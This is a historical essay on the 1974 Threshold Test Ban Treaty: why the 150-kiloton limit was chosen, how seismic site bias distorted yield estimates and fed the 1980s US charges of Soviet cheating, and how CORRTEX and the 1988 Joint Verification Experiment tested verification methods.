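An American delegation had flown to Moscow in May for what both governments called technical discussions, which its deputy head, Ifft, describes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Americans expected to stay a few days but stayed for five weeks. They held nine formal meetings in the first ten days and left with a complete treaty.

Romney, who had argued with the Soviets over magnitudes in 1959, led on seismic detection for the United States. The delegation also included Lynn Sykes and Gene Herron, academic geophysicists who did not represent any agency. Ifft says they were sometimes a useful counterweight to entrenched government views, "which were not always correct". Scientists from either side could walk up to a blackboard during a formal session and argue their case. In 1959 the Soviet delegation had refused informal meetings until the final week.

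A diplomat on the Soviet delegation remembered the technical talks in much the same way, and was pleased by how closely the specialists on the two sides understood each other. He also recalled that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built the weapons had argued for a sliding scale, with one or two tests a year above a megaton, three or four of about 500 kt, and so on downwards. The diplomats realised that this would need much stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that a limit allowing megaton explosions would be hard to explain to other countries. The Americans would not discuss numbers yet anyway. The two delegations finished the text and had it printed on treaty paper with a blank space for the limit.

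### Why 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the missing figure, 150 kt, at their summit from 27 June to 3 July. Accounts of how they reached it differ.

According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kt, and Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Kissinger raised the offer because he had learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150 kt. Ernest Graves, an army general then working on the weapons programme, recalled in an oral history that the first proposal was 50 kt. He had the weapons laboratories study that limit, and they concluded that it would seriously hamper new warhead designs.

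William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, told the Soviet diplomat at an embassy reception in 1984 that the American military had wanted a limit of 600 kt. Kissinger thought this far too high and settled on 200 kt with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. He then decided that 200 was also too high and had Nixon propose 150. In this version, Brezhnev conferred with his colleagues in another room and came back to accept. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until, according to the Soviet interpreter, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen.

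The diplomat was not in the room and wrote the story down ten years after the summit, but Hyland was at the meeting recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. According to that record, the Americans had proposed 150 kt that morning and Brezhnev accepted, calling it "a big concession on our part". This is consistent with the Soviets having hoped for a higher limit. The record contains no quarrel with Gromyko, but it covers only one of several meetings. The American accounts may also be compatible with Hyland's, since different agencies could easily have started with different numbers.

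None of these accounts describes 150 kt as the lowest limit the two sides could monitor. Van der Vink and Paine report that officials thought stations outside the testing country could easily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kt. They think 150 kt was most likely chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work. The limit also removed a Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas, and tests in Alaska had become politically difficult, while the Soviet Union was free to use Novaya Zemlya, where it had apparently exploded about 3,000 kt underground.

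The limit took effect in the spring of 1976. Graves had insisted on an eighteen-month delay and obtained extra money to finish the tests that needed higher yields. Van der Vink and Paine say that the American devices tested in this period had yields two to seven times the limit. In 1987 the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified that the tests had given the United States enough data to certify its new strategic warheads, and he assumed that the Soviets had done the same. Because of these tests, uncertainty about the yields of the other side's later explosions seemed less important at first.

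Brezhnev preferred a complete ban and asked for a promise to reach one within four or five years, but Nixon and Kissinger refused to set a date. The treaty therefore commits both sides to keep their underground tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating towards ending them all, according to PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

### What the protocol promised

Each side was to conduct nuclear tests only at declared sites and to tell the other what lay beneath them. The treaty's protocol, a technical annex, covers the boundaries of each testing area and its geology, including the depth of the water table, the porosity of the rock and the speed of seismic waves through it.

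Each side also had to supply the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two nuclear tests from every "geophysically distinct" testing area for calibration, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The yields had to be as close as possible to 150 kt and no lower than 15 kt. Large tests were better for calibration because the treaty depended on telling 150 kt from slightly more, and small tests would have forced the monitor to extrapolate. The protocol did not require either side to set off an explosion just for calibration.

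The phrase "geophysically distinct" turned out to matter because the bias varies even within Balapan. Sykes later divided Balapan into three parts and found that yield estimates from P waves could not be more accurate than a factor of 1.4 unless each part had its own curve.

In a White House fact sheet, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (Ford Library), the administration pointed out that neither country had given the other data about its weapon tests before. But the two sides were to exchange the data only when they exchanged ratifications. The Senate did not act on the treaty, and they did not exchange the data until 1988. The two governments nonetheless agreed in 1976 to observe the treaty's yield limit, and for twelve years they did so without the information they had thought necessary to check it.

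The protocol could not help with explosions away from the test sites. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosives for industrial jobs such as digging canals and putting out burning oil wells, often in places where nobody had measured the bias. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit shows Kissinger warning Gromyko that yield estimates at such places could be off by "a factor of two to three". He suggested that each country supply the device for the other's peaceful explosions, which would have settled the yield without seismology. He said he was serious, though he expected Gromyko to refuse.

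Ifft and a colleague worked out the eventual solution with the deputy head of the Soviet delegation late one night in June, without instructions from either government. It left peaceful explosions to a separate treaty. Under the two treaties together, any nuclear explosion inside a declared test site counts as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere counts as peaceful, so the monitor does not have to judge what an explosion was for. The treaty on peaceful explosions, signed in 1976, provides for its own observers and on-site measurements, mostly for group explosions of more than 150 kt in total.

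### A lawful test that looks like 470 kilotons

Suppose the Soviet Union sets off a device of exactly 150 kt at Balapan, the largest the treaty allows. The Balapan relation gives the magnitude:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 = 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176) = 6.08

An American analyst with only the Nevada relation would convert that magnitude back into yield as follows:

log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, so Y is about 470 kt

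The analyst would conclude that the Soviets had exceeded the limit by a factor of three, though they had kept to it exactly and every station had recorded the explosion correctly. More stations would not correct the error, because they would only make the magnitude estimate of 6.08 more precise.

This calculation illustrates the effect using published formulas and does not reconstruct any American estimate. The US government kept its own constants secret, and from 1977 it made some allowance for the site. The result also depends on the choice of Balapan relation. Sykes proposed m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y, which gives a 150 kt test a magnitude of 6.20. Under the Nevada relation, that magnitude corresponds to about 650 kt. Evernden and Marsh, using their own version of the Nevada curve, equate magnitude 6.2 with 600 to 700 kt.

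The same mistake in Moscow would have made American tests look smaller than they were. A Soviet analyst who applied the Balapan relation to them would have estimated a legal 150 kt explosion in Nevada at about 44 kt, and judged an illegal 470 kt explosion to be just within the limit.

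## Uncertainty and the charge of Soviet cheating

The American mistake in that example resembled a real one. The two countries began observing the 150 kt limit at the end of March 1976. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American network for monitoring test bans, at first made no correction for the Soviet site, and it soon reported Soviet tests well above the limit. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft told President Ford about Soviet explosions that July. He wrote that the treaty's exchange of data should help measure yields once the treaty came into force, and that Washington had meanwhile sent Moscow a note saying it expected compliance. The Carter administration later protested in private, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the charge.

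In the 1980s the United States made the accusation publicly. It depended on yield estimates, which can be wrong in two quite different ways.

### Random and systematic error

The Office of Technology Assessment uses thermometers to explain the difference between random and systematic error. If people around a town all measure the temperature, some readings will be slightly too high and some too low, and averaging many readings reduces these random errors. But if every thermometer is off by the same amount because its zero is in the wrong place, the error is systematic, and averaging will not help. In yield estimates, the scatter between stations is mostly random, while a wrong correction for site bias is systematic.

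A tester who wants to cheat can exploit systematic error if he knows that the monitor's constants underestimate the size of his explosions, but he cannot exploit random error because he cannot know in advance which way it will fall. If the constants overestimate the size of explosions, an honest tester will repeatedly appear to be cheating.

Systematic and random errors are hard to separate in practice. When seismologists do not know the size of a systematic error, they often widen the margin for random error to cover it. Most of the uncertainty the United States quoted for Soviet tests near 150 kt came from this practice, because the United States had no Soviet explosions of known yield for comparison.

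### What a factor of two means

American officials usually described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. If a test has a true yield of 150 kt, 95 percent of the estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kt. The range is lopsided in kilotons because the errors are symmetrical in magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale. Estimates cluster near the true yield, with about half between 118 and 190 kt.

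If yield estimates are unbiased, half of all tests at exactly 150 kt will appear to exceed the limit, and countries have good reason to test at the limit. The State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding* records an American decision to test at design yields of up to 150 kt, and Washington could expect the Soviets to do the same. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if a country conducts twenty tests at exactly 150 kt, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kt or more. A few high estimates are therefore normal for a country that complies with the treaty.

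The Pentagon described the uncertainty differently. In early 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on test limits, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". A listener could easily conclude that 300 kt was a likely value, when it was the far end of the range. A 300 kt test has only about one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kt or less. The chance of this happening with two such tests is about one in 1,600, and with three, about one in 64,000. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a similar point at a hearing when he asked whether a cheat's 300 kt test might be estimated at 450 kt. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed that it might.

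The one-in-40 figure slightly overstates how hard it was to cheat. A cheating state needed only a reading too low to prove a violation, not one as low as 150 kt. By the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison with speeding tickets, such a reading could be as high as 190 kt. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300 kt test would read below 190 kt about one time in ten, and a 200 kt test more than two times in five. Repeated tests would still expose the cheating, since the chance of five 200 kt tests all reading below 190 kt is only about one in 60.

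But these odds multiply only if the errors are random. A systematic error that favours the cheat does so in every test, so a series of tests is hardly riskier than one. The size of the site correction therefore mattered more than the scatter.

The Nixon and Ford administrations considered an uncertainty of a factor of two good enough to verify the treaty. They reasoned that repeated tests above the limit would show up, and that a single test hidden within that uncertainty would not gain the Soviets much. In 1974 the factor of two covered only 90 percent of estimates, so by the later 95 percent convention it was about 2.5.

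### Combining independent measurements

The factor of two came from using P waves alone. Seismologists can also estimate yield from Rayleigh waves and from Lg waves, which stay trapped in the Earth's crust and can cross more than 2,000 km of a continent. Because the random errors of these methods are largely independent, averaging the results reduces the uncertainty. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula which, for *n* independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor of K, amounts to:

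combined factor = K^(1/√n)

With K = 2, two methods give 2^0.71, or about 1.6, and three give 2^0.58, or about 1.5.

| Uncertainty factor | 95 percent of estimates for a 150 kt test | Half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 75 to 300 kt | 118 to 191 kt |
| 1.5 | 100 to 225 kt | 130 to 173 kt |
| 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt | 138 to 164 kt |

The Defense Department's research agency tried this on explosions in Nevada. P waves alone gave a factor of 1.45, Lg waves 1.74, and a measure based on surface waves 2.13. A weighted average of all three gave 1.33. Most seismologists expected 1.5 or 1.6 for large Soviet tests, even if the Soviet site was not calibrated. According to van der Vink and Paine, officials kept telling policymakers that the factor was two because the government had not formally adopted the combined method.

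Combining methods would not have corrected a wrong constant for Soviet rock, which was the main source of the charges against Moscow.

### Half a correction

In 1977 the Air Force center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that P-wave estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction for site bias, but it recommended one about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be "conservative", meaning fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. They say the government never gave a reason for its choice.

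Their published formula for large explosions in Nevada shows what this did to the estimates:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Suppose the true bias is 0.40 and the analyst subtracts only 0.20. The magnitude is then still 0.20 too high, so log Y is too high by 1.25 × 0.20 = 0.25. Since 10^0.25 is about 1.78, the estimate for a 150 kt test will average about 267 kt. This error is nearly as large as the factor of two, and it is always in the same direction.

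The table repeats the calculation for other corrections, treating the factor of two as pure random scatter.

| Correction applied, if the true bias is 0.40 | Average reading for a 150 kt test | Share of 150 kt tests that appear to break the limit | Yield that reads, on average, as 150 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 kt | nearly all | 47 kt |
| 0.20 | 267 kt | about 95 percent | 84 kt |
| 0.40 | 150 kt | 50 percent | 150 kt |
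| 0.60 | 84 kt | about 5 percent | 267 kt |

The last row shows the danger the panel wanted to avoid. If the panel had chosen too large a correction, the Soviets could have tested at 267 kt and appeared to be at the limit. In 1977 the United States had no independent measurement of a Soviet test, so the panel had some reason to prefer a small correction. But with a small correction, nearly every Soviet test at the legal limit would look like a violation.

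The panel built its safety margin into the constant. If it had given its best estimate of the bias and added the margin separately, officials could have seen how much of the answer was caution. Officials who later applied the factor of two to the results were therefore adding a second margin. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kt could read as 267 kt, which the factor of two would turn into "as high as 534 kt".

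Public accounts of Soviet tests varied widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put a Soviet test of 14 September 1980 at between 320 and 640 kt and called it a violation. Sykes and his colleagues calculated 150 kt for the same test, using unclassified data and a correction of 0.35.

### The official finding

On 23 January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements (Reagan Library, 1984). He accused the Soviet Union of violating some agreements outright, of having "almost certainly" violated the treaty limiting missile defences, and of having "probably" violated parts of another treaty. He said it was "likely to have violated" the yield limit on underground tests, and "likely" seems to have been the weakest of the four grades of certainty.

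Reagan reaffirmed the finding in a report of 1 February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) and again that December. In a March 1987 message (Reagan Library, 1987), he repeated that there was "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance" and again listed a likely violation of the test limit. The accusations also affected arms control beyond testing. Time magazine reported that Reagan told Congress Soviet cheating had made verification and compliance "the pacing elements of arms control today".

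### The case that the Soviets cheated

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published one of the more careful arguments that the Soviet Union cheated, *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). The paper starts from the fact that site bias cancels out when seismologists compare explosions at the same site. If one Soviet test produces much larger waves than another fired nearby, it probably had a larger yield, however the rock there affects the signal.

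The foundation reported that yields in eastern Kazakhstan nearly doubled within a year of the 1977 correction. If the tests of 1976 to 1978 were at the 150 kt limit, those after 1978 must have been near 300 kt. If the later tests were within the limit, the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which the foundation found very hard to believe.

The increase looks even larger in the published magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh report that the biggest Soviet tests rose from magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 in the following years, about a threefold increase in yield by their formula. Differences in rock within the test site could distort the comparison, but hardly by a factor of three.

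The foundation also saw a military motive for cheating. The Soviet Union was deploying new versions of its large missiles in the late 1970s and would have wanted to test their warheads above 150 kt. The foundation also suspected that the Soviet Union might supply false yields if the treaty's exchange of calibration data took place, which would make all its tests look smaller. Both suspicions were reasonable given Soviet secrecy. The foundation opposed ratification and thought the United States needed to test larger weapons itself, but that does not affect the argument about relative yields.

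### What the critics answered

Comparing early and late tests shows that yields increased, but it cannot show which group was at 150 kt. To determine that, an analyst must either know the true site correction or assume that the Soviets tested right up to the limit from the start.

The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the dispute in 1988 and doubted that assumption. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the limit took effect. The Soviets might also have moved their largest tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, where, according to Evernden and Marsh, they had held all their large tests before 1976. That explanation was speculative, but it is at least as plausible as a decision to start cheating in 1978.

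The office also reproduced estimates by Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates range from 140 to 176 kt using P waves alone. Adding surface waves where available brings the average to just under 150 kt and the highest estimate to 161 kt. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150 kt limit, as did roughly as many American tests when their yields were estimated the same way. The office found all the estimates consistent with yields of 150 kt or less.

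Evernden and Marsh argued for a larger bias correction than Sykes did but still got higher yields, because they used a different formula. With a bias of 0.45, the five largest Soviet tests in their analysis averaged about 175 kt. They suggested that rock properties or small errors in the formula might explain the excess over the 150 kt limit, and added that the Soviets would gain nothing technically from testing at 175 kt instead of 150. Raising the correction by another 0.05 magnitude units would bring the average down to 150 kt. Nobody then knew the bias that precisely, so the data could not rule out a modest violation, though they gave much less support to the idea of repeated tests at 300 kt.

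Evernden and Marsh also used American intelligence estimates, which put the warheads on Soviet missiles deployed between 1973 and 1976 at 300 to 600 kt. Before the limit took effect, the Soviets had set off five very similar explosions at Novaya Zemlya. A correction of 0.2 gives these explosions yields of 600 to 800 kt, which matched no known Soviet warhead, while a correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500 kt. This supports a larger correction, assuming the Soviets tested these warheads at full yield. It also weakens the military motive for cheating, because the Soviets would already have tested weapons of this size legally, although the Heritage Foundation was concerned with later versions of the missiles.

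The Livermore laboratory's judgement is probably the most telling, because it designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to defend the Soviet record. Michael May of Livermore wrote that its internal documents contained no findings of cheating on the treaty, and its director, Roger Batzel, repeated this to Congress in 1985. The laboratory concluded from statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kt.

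The seismologists turned out to be about right. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* puts the bias at around 0.35, which fits the joint measurements the two countries made at each other's test sites in 1988.

### Who had to prove what

In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained to a House committee why the US government had called a Soviet violation "likely". He said the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and the United States could not yet do that.

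Burns counted reasonable doubt against the accused, though in a criminal court it protects them. He also told the committee that the evidence as a whole strengthened the finding. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a series of reviews had found no technical basis for the finding.

Burns at least stated his standard openly, so members of Congress could question it. The half correction put a similar burden on the Soviet Union without anyone saying so. The treaty allowed 150 kt, but if the true bias was 0.40, a Soviet test had to stay below about 84 kt to have a better than even chance of appearing legal, a limit no negotiator had agreed to. The Soviets could not dispute the constants because they were secret. Estimates reached policymakers as numbers of kilotons that looked like plain measurements.

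Any monitor has to decide how to treat uncertainty, and a government may reasonably want extra protection against a dangerous rival. But when it builds that preference into a constant in the seismic model, the two sides cannot discuss how much risk is acceptable without also arguing about geology.

### Whether opponents of a test ban exploited the doubts

Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that opponents of a complete test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in order to delay one. They say the institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable had a conflict of interest because they opposed further limits. Van der Vink and Paine had interests too. Both favoured a ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of university seismologists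 and had directed the 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, so that study is not independent support for his argument.

The Reagan administration openly called a complete ban a long-term objective and said that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. Evidence is needed to show whether this position affected its judgement about verification.

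The U.S. government considered accuracy within a factor of two adequate in 1974, but by the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3. That was the accuracy it claimed for CORRTEX, the on-site method it was urging the Soviets to accept. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed the standard had been chosen to fit the method. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, though the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. That year Barker complained that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields.

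Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a complete ban, and that time spent discussing it would slow the demand for one. This is good evidence that some officials wanted delay, but it concerns the choice of method and does not show that anyone inflated Soviet yields.

The low correction is harder to blame on opponents of a ban. A scientific panel chose it in 1977, when President Carter was seeking a complete ban. Supporters of a ban also helped keep the constants uncertain. Carter withdrew the threshold treaty from the Senate, partly because his administration feared that opponents would attach conditions that made a complete ban impossible. Ratification would have triggered the exchange of test yields, which would have given scientists a chance to measure the bias directly.

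*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes the stronger charge that the accusations were known to be false from the beginning. It points out that sound methods for estimating Soviet yields were in the scientific literature several years before the treaty. This shows that officials could have known better, but not that they did, because the estimates they received put Soviet tests above the limit.

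The government raised its correction several times during the decade. In its first report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and told Congress only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

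## Calibration by exchanged data and joint measurement

By the mid-1980s the argument over Soviet compliance was largely about one constant, the correction for Soviet rock. More recordings from abroad were unlikely to settle it, because the monitor lacked a Soviet explosion of known size. Calibration means setting a model's constants using events whose true values are known. Suppose a Soviet test produces magnitude 6.06 and Moscow reveals that its yield was 140 kt. If the slope B is 0.75, then A = 6.06 − 0.75 × log₁₀ 140 = 4.45, and the monitor no longer has to adapt a constant from Nevada.

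The monitor has to trust the declared yield of 140 kt. If Moscow declared 100 kt instead, A would come out at 4.56 and every later estimate would be too low in the same proportion, so a 210 kt test would be estimated at 150 kt.

A country that tests nuclear weapons knows its own yields mainly from radiochemistry, which compares the materials in the device with the debris left after the explosion. Governments don't usually consider this method for verifying treaties, because a rival who analysed the debris could learn about the weapon's design (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*). So the tester must either disclose its yields or let the rival bring another kind of instrument to the site.

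A good calibration also requires more than one explosion. Garbin (1989), in *Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS*, tested this at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, by treating Nevada as a foreign test site. He had 253 explosions of known yield and recordings from stations 110 to 400 km away. The last column of the table converts his error factors to the 95 percent convention, assuming errors in the logarithm of yield follow a bell curve.

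| Calibration | Error factor, one standard deviation | Equivalent 95 percent factor |
|---|---|---|
| One curve for all of Nevada, all yields | 1.55 | about 2.4 |
| One curve for all of Nevada, under 20 kt | 1.66 | about 2.7 |
| One curve for all of Nevada, 80 to 250 kt | 1.21 | about 1.45 |
| Sandia's routine method, with many small regions and similar past tests | 1.16 | about 1.35 |

Near the 150 kt limit, even a crude calibration works well, but a much lower limit would need a detailed one. Garbin measured how consistent the estimates were but did not test whether they were right on average. He had 66 known explosions in the 80 to 250 kt range, whereas the 1974 protocol provided for two for each testing area.

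### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Van der Vink and Paine recount that in 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the American delegation proposed putting a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew the offer because of new controls on exporting technology.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, arranged joint monitoring before the two governments did. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, and the two sides also planned Soviet stations near the Nevada site. Researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The Los Angeles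 Times' *The World* (1986) called it the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. American and Soviet scientists ran the stations together.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record in their first months. Moscow was therefore risking little. The scientists could use the stations to study how the local rock carried seismic waves, and they later fired chemical explosions for this purpose. But even with a seismometer near a test site, they could not determine the constant A without a known yield.

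The project's larger effect was political, because once the Soviets had admitted foreign instruments, it was hard to argue that they never would. The group's senior scientist, Thomas Cochran, described the project's later history to a Senate committee in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran, 1990). A second agreement, in June 1987, provided for moving the three stations and adding two. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey took over the American side with government money. By July 1990 four stations were sending data to the United States, and Cochran expected the total to reach 19. He estimated that setting up the network and running it for a year would cost a fraction of what a single on-site yield measurement did. Although he was promoting his own project, nobody doubted that seismometers were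 cheaper than the drilling needed for on-site measurement.

The Reagan administration was less interested. In June 1988 it told a House committee that comparing data from seismic stations on Soviet soil with its preferred method "would serve no practical purpose". Yet it repeated Barker's complaint that seismologists lacked data.

### How CORRTEX measures yield

The administration's preferred method was CORRTEX, which American laboratories had developed in the 1970s. It uses the shock wave that an explosion drives through the surrounding rock in the first few thousandths of a second, before it weakens into an ordinary seismic wave. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave.

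The monitoring team drills a second hole, called a satellite hole, parallel to the one holding the nuclear device and about ten metres away. It lowers an electrical cable to below the depth of the device, which is hundreds of metres down for a 150 kt test. When the device explodes, an electromagnetic pulse reaches the recorder at the surface and starts the clock. The shock wave then hits the cable, crushes it and short-circuits it at that point. As the wave spreads, it crushes the cable further up, and the recorder measures the remaining length at short, preset intervals. The radius of the shock wave at each moment can be calculated from that length with simple geometry.

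The last step is to convert radius into yield, using a formula from earlier American tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Hydrodynamic Methods of Yield Estimation* gives it in a form that simplifies to:

R = 6.29 × Y^0.175 × t^0.475

R is the radius in metres, Y the yield in kilotons and t the time in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave has a radius of 15.1 metres for a 150 kt explosion and 17.1 metres for a 300 kt explosion, so doubling the yield adds only two metres. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that a one-metre error in distance changes a yield estimate near 150 kt by about 50 kt. The team therefore has to survey the satellite hole very accurately along its whole depth.

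The formula holds only for a short interval, from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds for a 150 kt test, when the radius depends little on the type of rock. Scientists had established this for the rocks in which the United States had tested, nearly all of them in Nevada, but did not really understand why it was true. For one small explosion in dry, loose sediment, the formula gave on average about 60 percent of the true yield.

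Even in familiar rock, the analyst has to choose which part of the record to use. Van der Vink and Paine describe Piledriver, a 62 kt test in granite. Data from a 4.5-millisecond window gave yield estimates from 45 to 175 kt, with an average of 110. A narrower window gave an average of 60, very close to the actual yield, but analysts knew where to put it from earlier American tests in similar rock, so they were again relying on calibration.

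Finally, the method assumes that the shock wave starts as a sphere. A nuclear device and its measuring equipment are placed together in a canister up to 15 metres long. If the device is at one end, energy flows towards the other, which can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The tester therefore has to accept rules about how it packs and places its own weapon.

In August 1986 the Reagan administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. It based the prediction on four experiments in Nevada and limited it to explosions above 50 kt in the kinds of rock where the United States had tested. Officials often omitted the rock-type limit when they compared CORRTEX with seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that some scientists expected a larger error.

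Officials also called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, unlike seismology. Lamb rejects the distinction because both methods measure a signal that has travelled through rock and rely on a model of that rock to estimate the yield. He also rejects the claim that CORRTEX rules out systematic error.

Still, CORRTEX had an advantage at a site that nobody had calibrated, where the best seismic methods were accurate only to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6. Lamb expected proper calibration to improve this to 1.3. Garbin, whose laboratory had estimated yields seismically for more than 25 years, thought CORRTEX seemed to do better on individual American explosions and needed less calibration. But this advantage would disappear with use, because a few CORRTEX readings would supply the known yields that seismologists needed to calibrate their methods. Sykes recommended using it in this way at less familiar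 Soviet sites.

CORRTEX cannot measure secret tests. The monitor has to know where and when the explosion will take place, and the tester has to let the monitor drill a deep hole ten metres from the nuclear weapon.

### What each side wanted from its method

The United States argued for routine use of CORRTEX from 1983, while the Soviet Union preferred seismology. The official American reason was accuracy, but Frank Gaffney admitted that some officials also liked the method as a way to delay a complete ban. In October 1988 *Scientific American* reported that White House officials had privately given a similar explanation, saying they hoped the appearance of progress would draw attention away from supporters of a ban.

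The administration's treatment of its critics also suggests that accuracy was not its only concern. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not significantly improve on well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was "flawed". The committee asked for technical evidence but received none, and its chairman took the unusual step of complaining in a foreword to the hearing transcript. Van der Vink, who reports the dispute, was not neutral, but the foreword is in the public record.

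Accuracy and delay may both have mattered, perhaps to different officials. An official who believed that the Soviets had tested at 300 kt would have wanted a measurement that didn't depend on Soviet honesty about yields, and CORRTEX offered one.

Seismology suited the Soviets because it kept foreigners away from their weapons and, unlike CORRTEX, could support a complete test ban, which they were publicly seeking. A proper seismic calibration would also undermine the American charges against them, if they had kept to the limit. It is less clear why they eventually accepted CORRTEX. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after their moratorium failed to move Washington, Soviet negotiators wanted "not to offend" it while seeking agreements on other weapons. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapon designers, who were under growing pressure to stop testing, also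 found CORRTEX a useful diversion.

### Two explosions in 1988

The two sides got past the disagreement by trying both methods together. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, experts from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories, whom diplomats had called in to help, came up with the idea in Geneva in 1987 that each side would explode a device at its own test site while the other measured it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to this Joint Verification Experiment at their Washington summit that December, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in 1988. Both devices were to have yields between 100 and 150 kt.

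The first explosion, called Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August. In a statement that day, Reagan described the purpose as helping to reach agreement on effective verification of the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments classified the results, so the public learned of them mainly from newspapers.

| Explosion | Method | Reported yield |
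|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | CORRTEX | 155 to 163 kt |
| Nevada, 17 August | Soviet seismic stations far from the site | 140 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | American on-site measurement | 115 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Soviet on-site measurement | 122 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Sykes and Ekström, from seismic waves | 113 kt |

Taken at face value, the yield measured by the American method put the United States in breach of the treaty. But the State Department announced that the explosion was "in conformity" with the limit, and the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, called its yield "clearly below" 150 kt. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the seismic methods Washington had dismissed as unreliable indicated that the United States had complied.

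If the true yield was 140 kt, the CORRTEX reading of 163 kt was about 16 percent too high, well within its claimed accuracy of a factor of 1.3. The US government took it for granted that its own lawful test could read slightly high, after years of treating high readings of Soviet tests as evidence of likely violations.

The Soviet estimate of 140 kt is weaker evidence for seismology than it looks. TASS reported that 140 kt was also the planned yield, and its account does not show that the Soviet analysts made their estimate without knowing this. They had also received the yields of five earlier American tests that June, so the accuracy of their estimate may show how well seismology works after calibration, which was not in serious dispute.

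The Semipalatinsk results are more informative. The highest of the three estimates is only 8 percent above the lowest. Sykes and the seismologist Göran Ekström based theirs on a magnitude-yield relation that Sykes and his colleagues had built from explosions elsewhere, corrected for site bias. Surface waves gave them a maximum of 145 kt. American instruments had measured a Soviet weapon test on site, and the result fitted the larger correction for Soviet rock that seismologists had long wanted. However, one explosion is not enough to establish how accurate a method is, and the two explosions did not test whether either method would work at lower yields.

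### Yields that could be checked

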